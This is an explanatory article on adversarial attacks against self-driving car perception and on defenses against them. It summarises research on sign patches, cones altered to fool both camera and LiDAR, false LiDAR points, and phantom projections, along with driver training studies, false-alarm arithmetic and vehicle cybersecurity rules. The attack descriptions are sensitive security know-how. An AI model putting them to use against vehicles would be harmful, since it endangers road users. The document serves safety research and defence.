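With an ordinary classifier, the proof worked for only 4.8 percent of 2,000 test images of German signs. A square over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so a 30 looks like an 80. Training the classifier on images with squares blacked out raised the figure to 60 percent.

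The guarantee covers one square patch that takes up no more than 2.4 percent of the image. It doesn't cover several separate stickers, like those in Eykholt's experiment. The proof also requires a clean image and the correct label, so a car's software can't check whether the guarantee applies to a sign ahead. When the researchers attacked the retrained classifier with computed patches, the defense raised its accuracy only from 80.7 to 85.7 percent. All the patches were digital. The software may also need to run hundreds of classifications for a single image.

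### Why combining sensors can fail

A car with several sensors seems to have a natural defense, since an attack on the camera shouldn't affect the LiDAR. Suppose each sensor misses one traffic cone in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same cone only once in a million times. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{LiDAR misses, given that the camera has})$$

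An attack designed to fool both sensors can bring both factors close to 1.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, fooled both sensors by changing an object's shape. A sticker barely affects LiDAR, but a change of shape alters both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. The researchers' software adjusted the surface of an ordinary traffic cone until Apollo's camera and LiDAR networks both failed to detect it. The altered cone looked slightly worn. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 kilometers per hour hit this cone in all 100 runs and a normal cone in none. Both sensors missed the altered cone in every frame, so Apollo had no correct detection to fall back on.

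In smaller physical tests, a vehicle's LiDAR missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. On a miniature road, camera and LiDAR both missed a cone at about one-seventh scale at 18 of 20 positions. The researchers had full knowledge of Apollo's networks and never tested the attack on a moving automated car. Adding radar might make the attack harder, but *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes an object that fools camera, LiDAR and radar together.

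An attacker may not need to affect both sensors. Some newer systems feed camera and LiDAR data into one network, which learns how to combine them. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, made such a network miss a car by adding a few false LiDAR points above it, without changing the camera images. Another method, the frustum attack, places false LiDAR points along the camera's line of sight to a real object. A camera image doesn't directly show distance, so the points can match the object in the image while putting it at the wrong distance.

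Systems that combine the sensors by a fixed rule face a trade-off. If the software accepts an object that either sensor reports, an attack that hides a real object has to fool both sensors, but an attack that creates a fake one has to fool only one sensor. If both sensors must agree, the reverse is true. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian apparently followed the first rule.

Combining sensors still makes most attacks harder, because most target one sensor. In Chen's simulations, for example, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident in the distance attack. But Khan and colleagues found that few of the 48 studies they reviewed had examined combined sensors, and that defenses which check whether the sensors agree were missing. To illustrate the gap, they simulated an attack that aimed an infrared laser at the camera while adding false LiDAR points, so that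 both sensors showed the same false object.

### Tests against attackers who know the defense

Attackers can study a published defense and design around it, so a test with an older attack may greatly overstate the protection. Cao and colleagues found that the best image filter they tried reduced their cone's success rate to 66 percent, and that retraining the camera network in a separate test reduced it to 69 percent. They noted that attackers were already known to be able to bypass such filters, but left testing this for later work. *AD²* (2026) detects interference that an attacker injects into a camera's signal with sound or radio waves, but it also assumes that the attacker is unaware of the detector.

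| Defense | Main result | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filtering of lane lines | Stopped 58.5–68% of false lines | No |
| GhostBusters | Caught 99.4% of phantom signs | Yes, with eight methods |
| AdROD, ten detectors on every frame | Cut success of a stop-sign patch from 73% to 20% in digital tests | Yes; success rose to 26% at worst |
| PatchCleanser with retrained classifier | Proof held for 60% of test images | Proof covers any attacker, but only one small patch |
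| Image filters against the altered cone | Cut success to 66% at best | No |
| AD² | Detected interference in simulation | No |

In the AdROD test, the attacker knew everything about the defense except the random numbers it would use on the road. The researchers also tried a patch designed to make the detectors agree, so that disagreement would not reveal the attack, but this made the patch less effective.

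### Explanations and training for drivers

Where software can detect an attack but not correct it, the driver needs to know what has happened. In *Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether explanations from the car help. They put people in a driving simulator with a Level 3 system and varied the type of perception attack, the system's reliability, and whether the car gave an explanation. Preliminary results suggest that explanations improved situation awareness more for some attacks than for others. Explanations can't help with a silent failure, because the car has to recognize that something is wrong before it can explain it.

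Training doesn't have this limitation, because the driver learns what to look for before the trip. In *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, Petkac (Old Dominion University, 2026) randomly assigned people to attack-recognition training or a placebo program, then tested them in a simulator. The training used the 3M method, in which learners make a mistake, find out how to avoid it, and practice until they master the task. Trained drivers looked more often at information relevant to the attack and controlled the car more steadily. The study covered three broad kinds of cyberattack, including system hacking, so its results may not apply to an altered sign or a hidden pedestrian.

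*How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (Parker, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested training and warnings in a driving simulator. The 32 young drivers faced false sirens, false dashboard lights, and a car that changed lanes by itself, but no errors in the car's perception. A quarter of them had received about ten minutes of training, a quarter received warnings during the attacks, a quarter had both, and a quarter had neither. The odds of pulling over were six to seven times higher with training alone than with neither. Drivers looked at the warnings, but warnings alone did not reliably change what they did. The warnings appeared about five seconds after the attack began, which would be too late for many perception errors.

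Trained drivers were more likely to pull over in all three situations, although a car is still drivable when the sirens or dashboard lights are false. Some drivers pulled over for the sirens, drove on when the noise stopped, and pulled over again when it restarted. Training may therefore have made people more cautious without making them better at judging which attacks were dangerous.

The other study, Lanigan's *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (2025), took place on real roads. Fifty people drove a 26,000-pound truck in Colorado with a researcher on board, and the researchers tampered with the instrument panel during each drive. One group had no warning. Another knew that a cyberattack was possible, and a third also received a simple protocol: check your surroundings, slow down and pull over.

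All 17 drivers who had the protocol stopped. In the group with no information, 83 percent of the professional drivers stopped, compared with 9 percent (one of 11) of the other drivers. Average reaction times were 30.29 seconds with no information, 16.12 seconds with the threat warning alone, and 7.53 seconds with the protocol. The journal version, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, concludes that awareness alone is not enough, though drivers in this experiment who had only the warning reacted, on average, in about half the time of those with no information.

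The perfect stop rate partly measures whether people followed an instruction they had just received. Every drive included an attack, so the study can't show how often the same people would have pulled over for a harmless fault. Lanigan notes that drivers who expect a cyberattack may be quicker to blame one for an ordinary warning light. Even 7.53 seconds is more than twice the time available in the earlier hidden-vehicle example.

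### How many warnings would be genuine

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one trip in a million involves an attack, that the car detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm per 1,000 trips. The chance that a given warning is genuine is

$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.99}{0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.999999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.001$$

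So only about one in 1,000 warnings would be genuine. A driver who made two trips a day would get a false alarm about every 16 months and a genuine warning about every 1,400 years, and would learn from experience to assume that any warning is false.

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of warnings that are genuine, but detecting the last 1 percent of attacks would hardly change it. For half of all warnings to be genuine, the car could give only about one false alarm per million trips. That would be hard to achieve, because a half-hour trip at 20 frames per second contains 36,000 frames. Even a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 trips means no more than one in 36 million frames.

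Requiring two different checks to agree before issuing a warning could reduce false alarms. If each had the accuracy in the example and their errors were unrelated, both would raise a false alarm on only one trip in a million, and about half of the joint warnings would be genuine. But their errors may well be related, since low sun or a dirty lens could cause false alarms in both checks.

### What to do with a doubtful warning

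When only one warning in 1,000 is genuine, a response is justified only if the harm it would prevent in a real attack is more than 1,000 times the harm or inconvenience it causes each time. Looking at the road and moving a foot over the brake causes almost none, so it is easily justified. Braking hard or stopping on a motorway shoulder might not be, because it is itself dangerous. A message such as "Watch the road and be ready to brake" would therefore be more useful than an announcement of a cyberattack, which might lead people to stop abruptly or search the dashboard for an explanation.

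The car could also slow down gently by itself while the driver looks. In the earlier example, a driver at 50 miles per hour who took 2.5 seconds to react hit the hidden vehicle at about 38 miles per hour. Suppose an alarm sounded 71 meters from that vehicle, where the car would normally have started braking, and the car immediately began to slow by 2 meters per second squared. After 2.5 seconds it would be traveling at about 39 miles per hour, with almost 22 meters left. If the driver then braked hard, the car would stop just short of the hidden vehicle.

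If the alarm were false, the car would lose 11 miles per hour before the driver canceled the slowdown. A vehicle following one second behind would close a little over a quarter of the gap, even if its driver did not react. A full emergency stop would leave much less margin.

A gentle slowdown would still depend on the software detecting the attack early enough, and it would do little against a dirty road patch, which acts too quickly. An attacker could also trigger the alarm to slow traffic, which is another reason to keep the automatic response mild. *AD²* suggests a related approach, in which the car switches to a backup controller when it detects an attack, but leaves this for future work.

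### What the rules require and what has happened so far

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024. The United States does not use it. The regulation requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, take measures against them, and keep monitoring for attacks after the cars are sold. Its list of example threats includes false satellite navigation messages and manipulated sensor data. Its sensor example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, which is very different from a projected image of a pedestrian. The regulation does not specify any tests using patches, phantoms or lasers.

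ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how to do this work. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, rate the harm and the difficulty of the attack, and decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. A carmaker could follow the standard, conclude that a roadside laser attack is too difficult to be likely, and add no defense against it. Neither document sets a minimum performance level for a perception system under attack.

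Malicious attacks on car perception appear to have caused no publicly confirmed crashes on public roads. Researchers carried out the successful attacks on full-size cars. In the closest public incidents, activists put traffic cones, which were real objects, on robotaxis in San Francisco, and a billboard unintentionally caused Andy Weedman's Tesla to stop.

This record could be incomplete, because a projected image or a laser leaves nothing at the scene, and an investigator who finds that a car failed to detect a truck has many ordinary explanations to consider first. But people who want to cause a crash also have simpler methods that work on human drivers too, such as removing a stop sign or putting a real obstacle on the road.

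The false-alarm example's rate of one attack per million trips is therefore probably much too high. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day. Even if only one in 100 of those trips used driver assistance, that rate would mean several attacks a day in the United States alone. At a lower rate, an even smaller share of warnings would be genuine.
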